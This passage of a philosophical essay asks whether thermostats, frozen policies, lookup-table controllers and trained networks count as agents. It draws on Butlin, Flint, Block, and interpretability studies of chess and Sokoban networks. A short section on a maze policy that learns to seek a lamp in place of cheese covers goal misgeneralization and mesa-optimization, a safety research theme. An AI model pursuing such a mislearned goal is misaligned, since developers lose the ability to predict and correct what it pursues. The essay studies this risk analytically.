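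He accepts results of this kind. He says that if engineers train one network to copy the behaviour of another that learned by reinforcement, the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. Future rewards explain the copy's behaviour only because they shaped the examples it learned from.

Butlin's main reason is that history can supply a standard of success. On a common theory in the philosophy of biology, the heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, and so a heart that fails to pump is defective. He argues that learning from feedback can supply standards in a similar way. When a system learns which sequences of actions bring more reward, the standard applies to the whole system's behaviour over time, and he calls this having a goal. The frozen program has such a standard from its own past, while the thermostat has only the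 function its designers gave it.

This argument is stronger than an appeal to intuitions about thermostats, but it needs a limit on whose learning counts. Butlin's definition requires outputs that result from "a process which includes learning". The thermostat literally meets this requirement, because its designers learned how heaters affect rooms and used that knowledge to keep people comfortable. Butlin's verdicts on planners and copies show that he means the system's own learning, but Kenton and colleagues are willing to include the designers' learning.

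### The thermostat together with its designers

If a thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with its *creation process*, meaning the design, training or evolution that produced it, is an agent. Similarly, training a reinforcement learning system in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they consider the training process an agent, but in general not the resulting policy. A frozen network that adapts within a single episode could be an exception.

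They concede that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it matters because it reveals that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever produced them. There is a reason the thermostat heats below 20 degrees and not above, and a model that begins with the finished device leaves that reason out.

But a bottle cap qualifies on the same terms. If bottles had wider necks, or if water dissolved plastic, the designer would have made a different cap. The same goes for hammers and doorstops, and even for a rock if somebody picked it out to block a pipe. A rock that fits the pipe by accident does not qualify. So including the creation process distinguishes things that somebody made or chose for a purpose from accidents, but not thermostats from bottle caps.

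Kenton and colleagues could accept this, since they already accept that a thermometer's blueprint can be a decision. But only the designer adapts, and she would respond to new conditions just as well if nobody had made a cap yet. It seems simpler to call the designer the agent and the cap her product. If the thermostat has a better claim to agency than the cap, this must be because it keeps correcting the temperature after her work is done, but such feedback alone is not enough under the causal definition.

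Frozen policies raise a more practical problem. Kenton and colleagues worry about goal-directed behaviour in conditions that designers didn't anticipate. Once deployed, a frozen policy may act in such conditions months after its training ended. It can still steer competently around obstacles towards a harmful result, even though its parameters no longer change.

The policy's apparent goal may also differ from the goal of the process that created it. For example, a program might learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lies under a lamp. If the experimenters had separated the two during training, the policy would have learned to go to the cheese, so the causal test applied to the training process identifies the cheese as the goal. But in a new maze, the frozen policy may walk past the cheese and go to the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this kind of mismatch, and we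 would miss it if we assumed that the policy has the same goal as its training.

A defender can rightly reply that withholding the word "agent" doesn't make the policy safe, and that the training still helps to explain why it goes to the lamp. But a developer who asks whether the finished policy has dangerous goals needs an answer about the policy itself. Butlin's account comes closer to giving one, because it allows a frozen policy to be an agent itself. However, it ties the policy's goal to the reward that shaped it, so it too has trouble describing a policy that has come to pursue the lamp.

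### Innate behaviour

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, include learning, planning and autonomy among seven capacities that agents have in varying degrees. They give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. If its behaviour is entirely innate, however, a strict learning requirement excludes it along with the thermostat.

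Dretske could accept this. An ancestor's internal state may have helped it to survive because the state indicated light, and the larva inherited the connection. Selection then explains why so many larvae have this connection, but an individual larva has it because of its genes, and nothing in its own life depended on what the state indicated. Butlin similarly says that natural selection modifies populations while learning modifies individual systems. Dennett's question still has some force, since it is not obvious why an explanation should matter less because it includes events before birth.

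Animals that can learn pose less of a problem for the view that an agent must learn. A spider spins its first web without practice, but Butlin notes that not everything an agent does is an action. The spider could be an agent because it has learned other things, even if spinning that web was not one of its actions.

Another reply is to count evolution as the creation process. Kosoy regards evolution itself as an agent, although not a very powerful one. *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception* presents the more usual view, that natural selection produces well-adapted instincts without either the organism or a supernatural provider having a purpose. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require a purpose, only that the larva's ancestors would have evolved differently in a different sea. But the definition is based on the idea that reasons move an agent's outputs, which fits evolution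 badly because evolution doesn't have expectations.

### Amnesia and the accidental duplicate

Consider a man who can no longer form lasting memories. He wants tea, finds the kettle empty and fills it. Nobody would say that he stopped being an agent when he lost his memory. If agency requires the ability to make lasting changes to one's own policy, however, he fails the test in the same way as a frozen network. (Real patients with severe amnesia can often still acquire some skills, so the case is a simplified one.)

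One reply is to count learning that lasts only a few minutes. The man has learned that the kettle is empty, and he acts on this before he forgets. This reply keeps the learning requirement, but a thermostat's sensor also picks up new information that affects what the thermostat does next, so we would have to explain why the man's short-lived knowledge counts as learning and the latest temperature reading doesn't. The answer is simpler on Butlin's account. The man learned long ago what kettles are for, and that learning still explains what he does, so he remains an agent.

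Philosophers imagine a *swampman*, a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use him against theories that base the content of thoughts on history, because he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. He could still talk, and he would change his route if he found the road flooded. A requirement that agents have already learned something would exclude him, while a requirement that they can learn, or would adapt, counts him as an agent from the moment he forms.

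Under Butlin's requirement, the swampman is not an agent at first, and Butlin says in a footnote that he thinks this is the correct verdict. The swampman would presumably become an agent gradually, as new learning began to explain what he did. Butlin also considers defining actions by their immediate causes, such as reasoning at the time. He objects that AlexNet and a trained game-playing network both do very little reasoning before each output, yet produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a good argument for using history to tell two trained networks apart, but it is less persuasive for the swampman, who reasons in the moment exactly as the original person does.

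Copies of trained networks are a more ordinary kind of duplicate. A company may train one network and run thousands of copies of its parameters, none of which has been through training itself. Each copy behaves as it does because of the original's training, whereas the swampman matches his original by accident. Anyone who bases agency on history will probably want to count the copies as agents. They must then accept that learning in one system can make another system an agent, and explain why an engineer's learning cannot do the same for a thermostat. One possible explanation is that the copies inherit the dispositions that training produced, while the engineer learned about heaters and then wrote a rule of a different kind from anything in her head.

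## The view that no line separates the thermostat from agents

The criteria so far exclude the thermostat, but they also exclude more plausible agents. Requiring internal search rules out plants and simple missiles, and strictly requiring learning rules out a sponge larva that behaves entirely by instinct. Some writers conclude that looking for a line is a mistake. Some of them count the thermostat as an agent. Others think that agency comes in degrees, that agents resemble each other without sharing a defining property, or that whether a system is an agent depends on how an observer describes it. These positions are independent enough that an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

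### Counting the thermostat in

The *Agents* section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment. Its examples include a dog, a worm, the wind, gravity, a lamp and a program that buys and sells. It defines *purposive* agents as those that prefer some states of the world to others and act to bring them about, and groups the rest as "nature".

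The textbook puts the thermostat in the purposive group. A thermostat senses the world and switches a heater, and it has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping people comfortable, though it arguably doesn't know that it has them. An agent's preferences are often its designer's. This approach suits a book about building things, because an engineer has to decide what a device should sense, do and prefer, whether it is a thermostat or a robot. But the textbook also treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption, which may be appropriate for a dog in one application and not in another, so it doesn't claim to have discovered that thermostats have purposes.

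Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a stricter test. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (the *basin of attraction*) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate mid-run, the program still ends at 1.414.

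A room with a thermostat passes because it returns to its usual temperature range from almost any starting temperature. If somebody opens a window and the room drops to 17, the heater runs for three steps and brings it back to 20.

Flint uses the definition to exclude several systems, including the bottle cap that troubled Filan. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Moving billiard balls don't qualify because a nudge changes where they come to rest, and a satellite is excluded because a nudge puts it permanently into a different orbit. Flint rejects the question of whether Filan's liver is optimizing his bank balance. Asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, because the man and the economy together form an optimizing system.

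His other essay, *Feedback is central to agency*, gives what I think is the best argument for including the thermostat. He suggests that an agent is a device that forms a feedback loop with the world. A self-driving car that searches for a plan has a second loop inside the first, because the search keeps correcting a candidate plan until it works, much as the car keeps correcting its position on the road. Search then looks like another feedback loop of the kind the thermostat already has. He also warns against treating search as the mark of sophistication. As far as anyone knows, a tree runs no search, yet it regrows lost limbs and redirects its roots when its water supply moves.

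### The ball in the bowl

A ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl also passes Flint's test, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point inside the rim and returns there after a push. Flint accepts this, and a ball in a valley is one of his main examples.

The room counts as an optimizing system even without a thermostat. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and an unheated room loses a tenth of the temperature difference at each step. From 20 degrees it cools to 18.5, 17.2 and 15.9, and it eventually settles near 5. If somebody warms it up, it will return to 5. If being part of an optimizing system were enough for agency, the room would contain an agent even without a thermostat.

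Flint doesn't draw that conclusion. He says that optimizing systems are a larger class than goal-directed agents, and he gives a tree as an example of an optimizing system that isn't a goal-directed agent. He also describes two properties that could separate the thermostat from the ball. *Duality* is the extent to which an observer can tell the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target and leave it just as robust. The entries for the two rooms below apply his terms.

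| System | Returns after a disturbance | Has a distinct controller | A small change moves the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | yes | no | no |
| Unheated room | yes | no | no |
| Room with a thermostat | yes | yes | yes, at the dial |
| Tree | yes | no | partly |
| Robot that places a vase | yes | yes | yes, in its memory |

A definition that requires all three properties would count the thermostat as an agent and exclude the ball. That is a reasonable definition of a controller, but it still draws a line, just below the thermostat. It also ranks the thermostat above the tree, although Flint considers trees more flexible than any machine people have built.

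A review published with Flint's essay argues that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without being told in advance which one it is in. The reviewer's practical objection to a broader theory of "optimization risks" is that it would have to cover pandemics and runaway warming along with AI, because bacteria spread and a warming climate may reinforce itself, though these risks call for very different solutions. This is a good reason not to treat Flint's definition as a definition of dangerous AI, but a weaker reason to deny that the thermostat is an agent, since a class can be worth naming even if its members pose different risks.

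### More and less

Flint imagines a robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. He then imagines a series of systems between the two, each able to cope with more kinds of disturbance than the last, and concludes that the difference is "a continuous gradient". On the view this suggests, the thermostat has a little agency, and asking where agency begins is as pointless as asking at what temperature a room becomes warm.

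The view fits well with Dennett's thermostat that gradually gains senses and knowledge. But there seems to be more than one scale. Flint points out that the robot makes the valley more robust in some ways and more fragile in others, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory could leave it inert or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No change that small would stop the ball from rolling down on its own. Each system therefore survives some disturbances that the other doesn't, so calling the one with the robot more robust overall means giving some disturbances more weight than others.

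The online essay *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses two spectrums on which agents can differ, rationality and the complexity of their representations. A thermostat ranks fairly high on rationality, at least if its only goal is to keep the temperature in its usual range, but near the bottom on complexity. A person who is very bad at getting what he wants might rank low on rationality and high on complexity. Saying that something has "a little agency" therefore doesn't specify where it falls on either spectrum, and two people who agree that agency comes in degrees can still disagree about whether a thermostat has more of it than a tree.

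Someone who wants to draw a line can accept that agency comes in degrees and still hold that the thermostat has none. If agency is measured by how well a system changes its policy when its actions begin to have different effects, an ordinary thermostat scores zero and even a clumsy mouse scores above zero. The line between none and some is not an arbitrary point on the scale. To rule it out, defenders of the graded view have to argue separately that the thermostat has a positive amount of the right quantity.

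### A family resemblance

The forum discussion *We are confused about agency* (2026) begins with a post about a slogan common among researchers who study the mathematical foundations of agency. The post's author thinks the slogan is about 65 per cent likely to be wrong. He compares agency to biological life, which has general principles, such as evolution, and common features, such as DNA, but also many different mechanisms. He suggests that agency may be similarly intricate without being mysterious.

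A participant in the discussion calls agents "an empirical cluster" with certain shared properties, such as learning, and planning to steer towards narrow targets. He doubts that any natural sharp definition exists. Another participant had given him a long list of systems to classify, and these are some of his answers:

| System | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | very weak agent, or not one |
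| Rocket steered with a Kalman filter | yes |
| Membrane of a bacterium | probably not a useful question |
| Nematode worm | yes |
| Amazon, the company | yes |
| United Kingdom | sometimes a useful description |
| Evolution by natural selection | no |

(A Kalman filter estimates a quantity, such as the rocket's position, by combining predictions with noisy measurements.)

This view is attractive because it describes how people use most words. They use the word "furniture", for example, without being able to define it precisely, so a borderline case like the thermostat is unsurprising. The participant was "not strongly opinionated" about the thermostat and preferred to discuss which properties of a particular algorithm matter for safety.

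But the cluster view gives no way to check its answers or settle disagreements about them. Of the properties he names, the thermostat has at most steering. The rocket adds an estimate of where it is, which isn't obviously learning or planning, yet it gets a clear yes. Evolution gets a clear no, although Kosoy counts it as an agent. The ball in the bowl is also a problem, because it reaches a narrow target. It is excluded only if "steering" means more than ending up at the target, and that further meaning is what the definitions were meant to explain.

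Others in the discussion worry that a cluster may be all people can see before they find the principle behind it. One points out that biologists before Darwin could have said they had plenty of information about living things while still missing the most important concepts. The comparison with life therefore supports the cluster view less than it first appears to.

Another commenter wants to exclude the thermostat outright. Agents, he says, maintain themselves, set their own goals and act without coercion, and a thermostat does none of this because people built it, maintain it and direct it. This criterion is clear, but it is a problem for anyone interested in AI because it also excludes a chess program, which didn't choose checkmate as its goal. It would even exclude a system that pursued a goal from its users with great skill and no restraint.

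### Agency relative to a frame

On the remaining view, whether a system counts as an agent depends on who describes it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from an account of agency due largely to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A system is an agent if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

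The argument about the boundary uses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, an observer could draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the program's best policy can differ between the two. An observer could also put the thermostat's heater on either side of the boundary.

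A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues use the causal definition in *Discovering Agents* to make this distinction exact, and point out that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Having a goal is the hardest condition to apply, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Even a broken thermostat with a constant output can have the goal of producing that output. Researchers exclude such goals by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple goals, but they also have to choose that principle.

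An observer has to decide which changes count as adapting. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The thermostat counts as adaptive if a change of action is enough, but not if its policy has to change.

These choices are enough to produce opposite verdicts on one thermostat:

| Condition | A frame that includes it | A frame that excludes it |
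|---|---|---|
| Boundary | sensor and switch | sensor and switch |
| Source of action | changes to the heater come before anyone builds the thermostat | changes to the heater come after installation |
| Goal | must predict the switching better than chance | must be much shorter to state than the rule |
| Adaptation | output changes with the reading | rule changes when the heater's effect does |

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They do not define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, leaving both to later work.

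### Every deterministic device has a goal

McGregor and colleagues, who studied Dennett's intentional stance, come closest to a mathematical version of this view. They assume that an observer knows a system's entire policy, including how it would respond to readings it has never received. The observer then imagines a *teleo-environment*, which takes in the system's actions, sends back readings, and marks each step as a success or not. The system doesn't receive the mark. Its policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes", so it needn't resemble the real one.

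Some of these attributions are as trivial as a reward of zero. It is more demanding to ask for a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one, and the theorem that every deterministic policy has one depends on a simple construction. For the thermostat, suppose that readings arrive at random. At each step there is a probability of one half of success, provided that the system has always heated below 20 degrees and never otherwise. A single wrong setting ends its chances for good. The thermostat is then certain to succeed eventually. A device that first goes wrong at the fourth step has had only three chances, so its probability of success is:

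1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875

The same construction works for a timer, or for the triangle that turns whenever it faces a wall. It fails for a device that tosses a coin. If heating first leads to success with probability a, and waiting first with probability b, the device succeeds with probability (a + b)/2. This is never more than the larger of a and b, and equals it only when a = b, in which case a device that always heats first does just as well. So the theorem separates deterministic systems from random ones and doesn't help distinguish agents from thermostats.

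A further theorem shows that the thermostat's supposed beliefs can keep making sense as new readings come in. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after a few steps is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must assume it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose the first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to a place where action A brings another success. Otherwise it leads to an identical-looking place where only action B brings success. Since one success is enough, the system should choose B, as if it were in the less likely place.

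McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that their work casts doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose, even in principle. But Orseau and colleagues can give a very small weight to a contrived goal like the one in the construction above. The theorem gives no reason to think that every system would get the same result once the goals were weighted, though it does mean that any distinction between systems has to come from the weights.

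McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework determines which beliefs and goals an observer may consistently attribute, but not which attributions are better. They call this a crucial missing component and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on real systems. For example, suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he exits with probability p at each one, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. So without memory, a random policy can be the only best one. This shows that limits change which policies a goal can single out, but it doesn't exclude the thermostat.

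They also remain neutral on whether "true" agency requires something more. They aim to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, which they think is worth knowing even if the sceptics are right that it isn't one. Their theorems concern only outward behaviour, so they have no bearing on whether agency requires internal search.

### Is every frame as good as any other?

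A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither is the real speed, but "105 km/h relative to the train" is wrong. When a property depends on the frame in this sense, people have to state their frame, and the answer is then a matter of fact. In a frame where adapting means changing the rule, the thermostat fails for every observer.

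Abel and colleagues sometimes seem to want a stronger conclusion, because they describe the choices within a frame as arbitrary. But their argument shows only that at least two plausible choices exist in many cases, and calling them plausible implies that some choices are worse than others. A frame in which adapting meant rewriting one's own genes would exclude every human being, and nobody would take it seriously. If a person is an agent under every plausible frame and a thermostat is an agent under only some, that difference between them is informative.

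The same dispute occurs in *We are confused about agency*. One commenter argues that the separation between an agent and its surroundings exists only in people's descriptions of the world. Another replies that a chair and the floor it stands on separate where they do because the bonds within each are much stronger than the bonds between them. Similarly, when two people exchange comments online, far more information flows within each brain than between them. Any sufficiently detailed description would have to include these differences. This seems right about boundaries, but it is less clear that goals have anything as measurable as the strength of a bond.

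A third commenter asks whether anybody can show on theoretical grounds that physics isn't an agent. Physicists can write many laws of motion by saying that a body takes the path on which a quantity called the action is smallest (strictly, stationary), which is easy to redescribe as a preference. He thinks any approach to AI safety that faces this obstacle has deeper problems. But anyone who describes physics as an agent has to say what the description adds, and here it adds nothing to the equations.

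Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. The purpose of the question often narrows the choice too. A heating engineer can harmlessly say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. A developer who needs to know whether a system will find another route to its goal when somebody blocks the first one has to use a frame in which agency requires that ability, and the thermostat is not an agent in such a frame. Kenton and colleagues make their verdicts relative to a choice of variables, and Orseau and colleagues make theirs relative to an observer's assumptions, so both groups can accept the weaker form of frame-dependence and keep their tests.

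## Whether inner workings matter when behaviour is the same

Two observers can agree about everything a controller does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because only one of them takes its inner workings into account. The controller that compared eight heating schedules was a toy example of this problem, but control engineers deliberately design pairs of controllers that behave identically, where one computes its best action at every step and the other looks it up.

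### One control law, two controllers

In *model predictive control*, a controller makes a new plan at every step and applies only its first setting, as the eight-schedule controller could. Each plan must minimise an objective function while staying within all limits.

Suppose that the heater in our room has a dimmer, so that its power u can be anything from 0 to 1, and the temperature changes by −0.5 + 1.5u at each step. A controller that looks one step ahead has to find the u that minimises:

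(T − 0.5 + 1.5u − 20)², where 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

It could solve this problem afresh for every reading. But an engineer could also solve it once for all readings. If neither limit gets in the way, the best power makes the bracket zero, so u = (20.5 − T)/1.5. This lies between 0 and 1 only if T is between 19 and 20.5. In a colder room the heater can do no better than full power, and in a warmer one it should be off. The whole solution fits in three rows:

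| Temperature | Power |
|---|---|
| below 19 | 1 |
| 19 to 20.5 | (20.5 − T)/1.5 |
| above 20.5 | 0 |

Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, gave an algorithm that does this for linear systems with limits on their states and inputs. Each combination of limits that the best plan may run into has its own linear formula for the settings and its own region of states where that formula is correct. They showed that neighbouring formulas always give the same settings where their regions meet, as they do here at 19 and 20.5 degrees. Engineers call the result explicit model predictive control. According to *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, it keeps all the stability and performance of the original controller but replaces a demanding calculation at every step with a simple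 one, which should suit small, fast devices.

The drawback is the size of the table. If the controller plans N steps ahead, each setting can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, so there are 3^N combinations, or 27 for three steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Our room is an easy case, because the best plan is always to head for 20 degrees as fast as possible and stay there. Only 2N + 1 combinations occur, and the first setting always follows the same three rows. Most systems are harder. Jost and Mönnigmann note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, describe a dramatic increase as engineers add states, inputs and constraints. Rossiter and Grieder, in *Using Interpolation to Simplify Explicit Model Predictive Control*, warn that coding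 and running the full table may be more work than solving the original problem each time.

The search criterion treats the two controllers differently. A controller that starts from a guess and keeps improving it until it finds no further improvement is an optimizer, for the same reason that gradient descent is. The explicit controller is not, because it only finds the row of its table for the region that contains the current temperature and doesn't search for the option that scores best. Orseau and colleagues' method gives both controllers the same probability of agency, since it uses only the record of inputs and outputs, which is identical for both.

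Even the controller that solves the problem at every step might not search. It could calculate (20.5 − T)/1.5 directly and limit the result to between 0 and 1, without considering alternatives. Many mathematical methods find the best answer this way, so a system can solve an optimization problem without searching.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines a much larger lookup table. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far.

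Such a machine could reply sensibly to anything anybody typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

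One objection is that any machine's intelligence could be credited to its designers. Block replies that designers can also give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. Another objection is that people could detect the table by asking about this morning's news, which it can't discuss. But an intelligent person may not know the news either, and the programmers could make the table imitate someone who has been on a desert island for 25 years.

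Part of this carries over to agency. If the same behaviour can come from a mind or from a list, it can presumably also come from an agent or from a list, and a purely behavioural test will not detect the difference. The explicit controller resembles Block's machine in that somebody did the optimizing before it ran.

But Block's conclusion is weaker than the search criterion. He argues that at least one kind of processing cannot be intelligent, but explicitly doesn't claim that all intelligence works in the same way. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but have very different psychological mechanisms from ours, and he thinks denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism. Somebody could accept all of this and still hold that an agent need not search, as long as it doesn't simply look up its actions.

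The argument that the credit belongs to the programmer also works less well for agency. We call whoever thought of a reply clever, so it is natural to credit the programmer, but agency concerns what is acting now. If somebody opens a window years after the engineers have left, the explicit controller turns up the heat, and nothing else is controlling the temperature. There may be other reasons to deny that it is an agent, but it doesn't seem to be enough that somebody else worked out its table.

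### New conditions and impossible tables

Defenders of the search criterion also argue, more practically, that a system that searches should behave differently from a table-driven one in conditions the table never covered. For our two controllers this is only partly true. Suppose somebody fits a weaker heater, so that the temperature changes by −0.5 + u, and updates neither controller. The room then settles at 19.75 degrees under both, because they follow the same law and the one that plans is using a false model.

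The difference appears when an engineer corrects the model. In the planning controller she changes one number, from 1.5 to 1, and the controller then finds the right power for every temperature. In the explicit controller she has to change both the formula and one of the boundaries. That is easy with three rows, but with thousands of regions she would have to run the whole algorithm again. The same is true when she changes the goal, because the planning controller stores its goal and model separately from its actions, so a change to either affects what it does at every temperature.

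However, a table could in principle also include the model and the goal as inputs, with a row for every possible combination. It would then match the planner even after the correction. The argument from new conditions therefore depends on the claim that nobody could build such a table.

Block faced the same issue, since his machine would be too large to build. An hour's test might involve 100 sentences. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words (a figure he calls arbitrary), there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. He also considers a definition that requires both sensible replies and a way to avoid this exponential growth in possible conversations. He calls the extra condition ad hoc, and points out that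 anyone who adds it has already conceded that internal processing matters.

Block then gives a counterexample to the amended definition, a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in her body. It needs no enormous table and can go on for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. He thinks it isn't intelligent either, though he admits that this takes some discussion. This is harder to accept than his claim about the table, because the calculation reproduces every step of the person's thinking.

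Logical possibility matters less to somebody who wants to predict what a system will do. If they had a complete list of the system's responses to every input, knowing its inner workings would add little, except to show how it would respond to alterations. But nobody has such a list for a trained network. Developers have a limited number of tests, and the results may fit both a network that searches for ways to achieve a bad goal and one with a collection of habits that happen to produce the same behaviour. Knowing how the network works can help them decide between the two, so inner workings matter as evidence even to somebody who thinks agency is entirely a matter of behaviour.

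### Does training favour search?

A network too small to hold a lookup table can still avoid search by relying on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that each cover many situations. A chess player, for example, might favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, without working out what happens next.

Hubinger and colleagues expected a bias towards simple programs to favour search, because one short search procedure can replace many rules. Some AI safety researchers doubt this, since a trained network usually does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, while typical search algorithms evaluate a huge number of candidates, often millions, before returning an answer. Ordinary training also doesn't directly reward networks for having short descriptions, and modern networks have many parameters to use. Under these conditions, a large collection of fast heuristics may do better than a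 short but slow search procedure.

When people solve a problem, they may consider only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. If that hardly counts as search, then people, the clearest examples of agents, barely meet the search criterion, which is supposed to distinguish agents from thermostats.

This is a good argument against expecting networks to learn exhaustive search. It is less convincing against modest look-ahead, since a network can work on several possibilities in parallel, and some networks do several rounds of calculation before they act. The dispute is also partly about what "search" means. Some researchers use the word for any general procedure that accepts a wide range of problems and returns a good plan for each, whether or not it tries out candidate plans. By that definition, the test is whether somebody can give the system a new goal,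 so a program that solved each problem directly by algebra would qualify.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can find out what a network computes by using probes, as Arghal and colleagues did, or by altering its internal activity and checking whether the output changes. The heating controllers show why probes are not enough. The next temperature is T − 0.5 + 1.5u, so a simple probe could calculate it from the explicit controller's reading and output, even though that controller never predicts anything. An intervention would distinguish it from the planning controller. If the planning controller stores a predicted temperature for each power it evaluates, an engineer can change its behaviour by overwriting one of these predictions, whereas the explicit controller has none to overwrite.

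In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through future moves, but they studied only the policy network without the search. This network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it plays at a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

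They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White's knight moves to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activity it stores for h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered position into the network's run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example, the third move counting Black's reply) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the one the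 first move goes to, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

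Together these results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but they don't show search in the strict sense. Jenner and colleagues say they studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose difficult positions where the network had succeeded, so the results are a poor guide to how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

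This version of the network learned to imitate the output of searches that an earlier version had carried out, which is roughly what an engineer does when she turns a planning controller into an explicit one. The engineer's process produces a table, but the training produced a network that does some looking ahead itself.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Cruz also reports evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. This comes closer to search because it suggests that the network has candidates to choose from. To meet the definition, the network would also have to score these candidates and use the scores to choose its move.

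Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine what the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions the network seems to lose before its final output. It concludes that the look-ahead still works in these cases but that learned priors override it. An observer who found the mechanism and assumed that the network would act on it would therefore sometimes predict the wrong move. This makes it harder to hold that agency is a fact about an algorithm, since a system can contain the right algorithm and not follow it.

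### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure, but it has a memory and runs three rounds of calculation before each move.

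Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given only the board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

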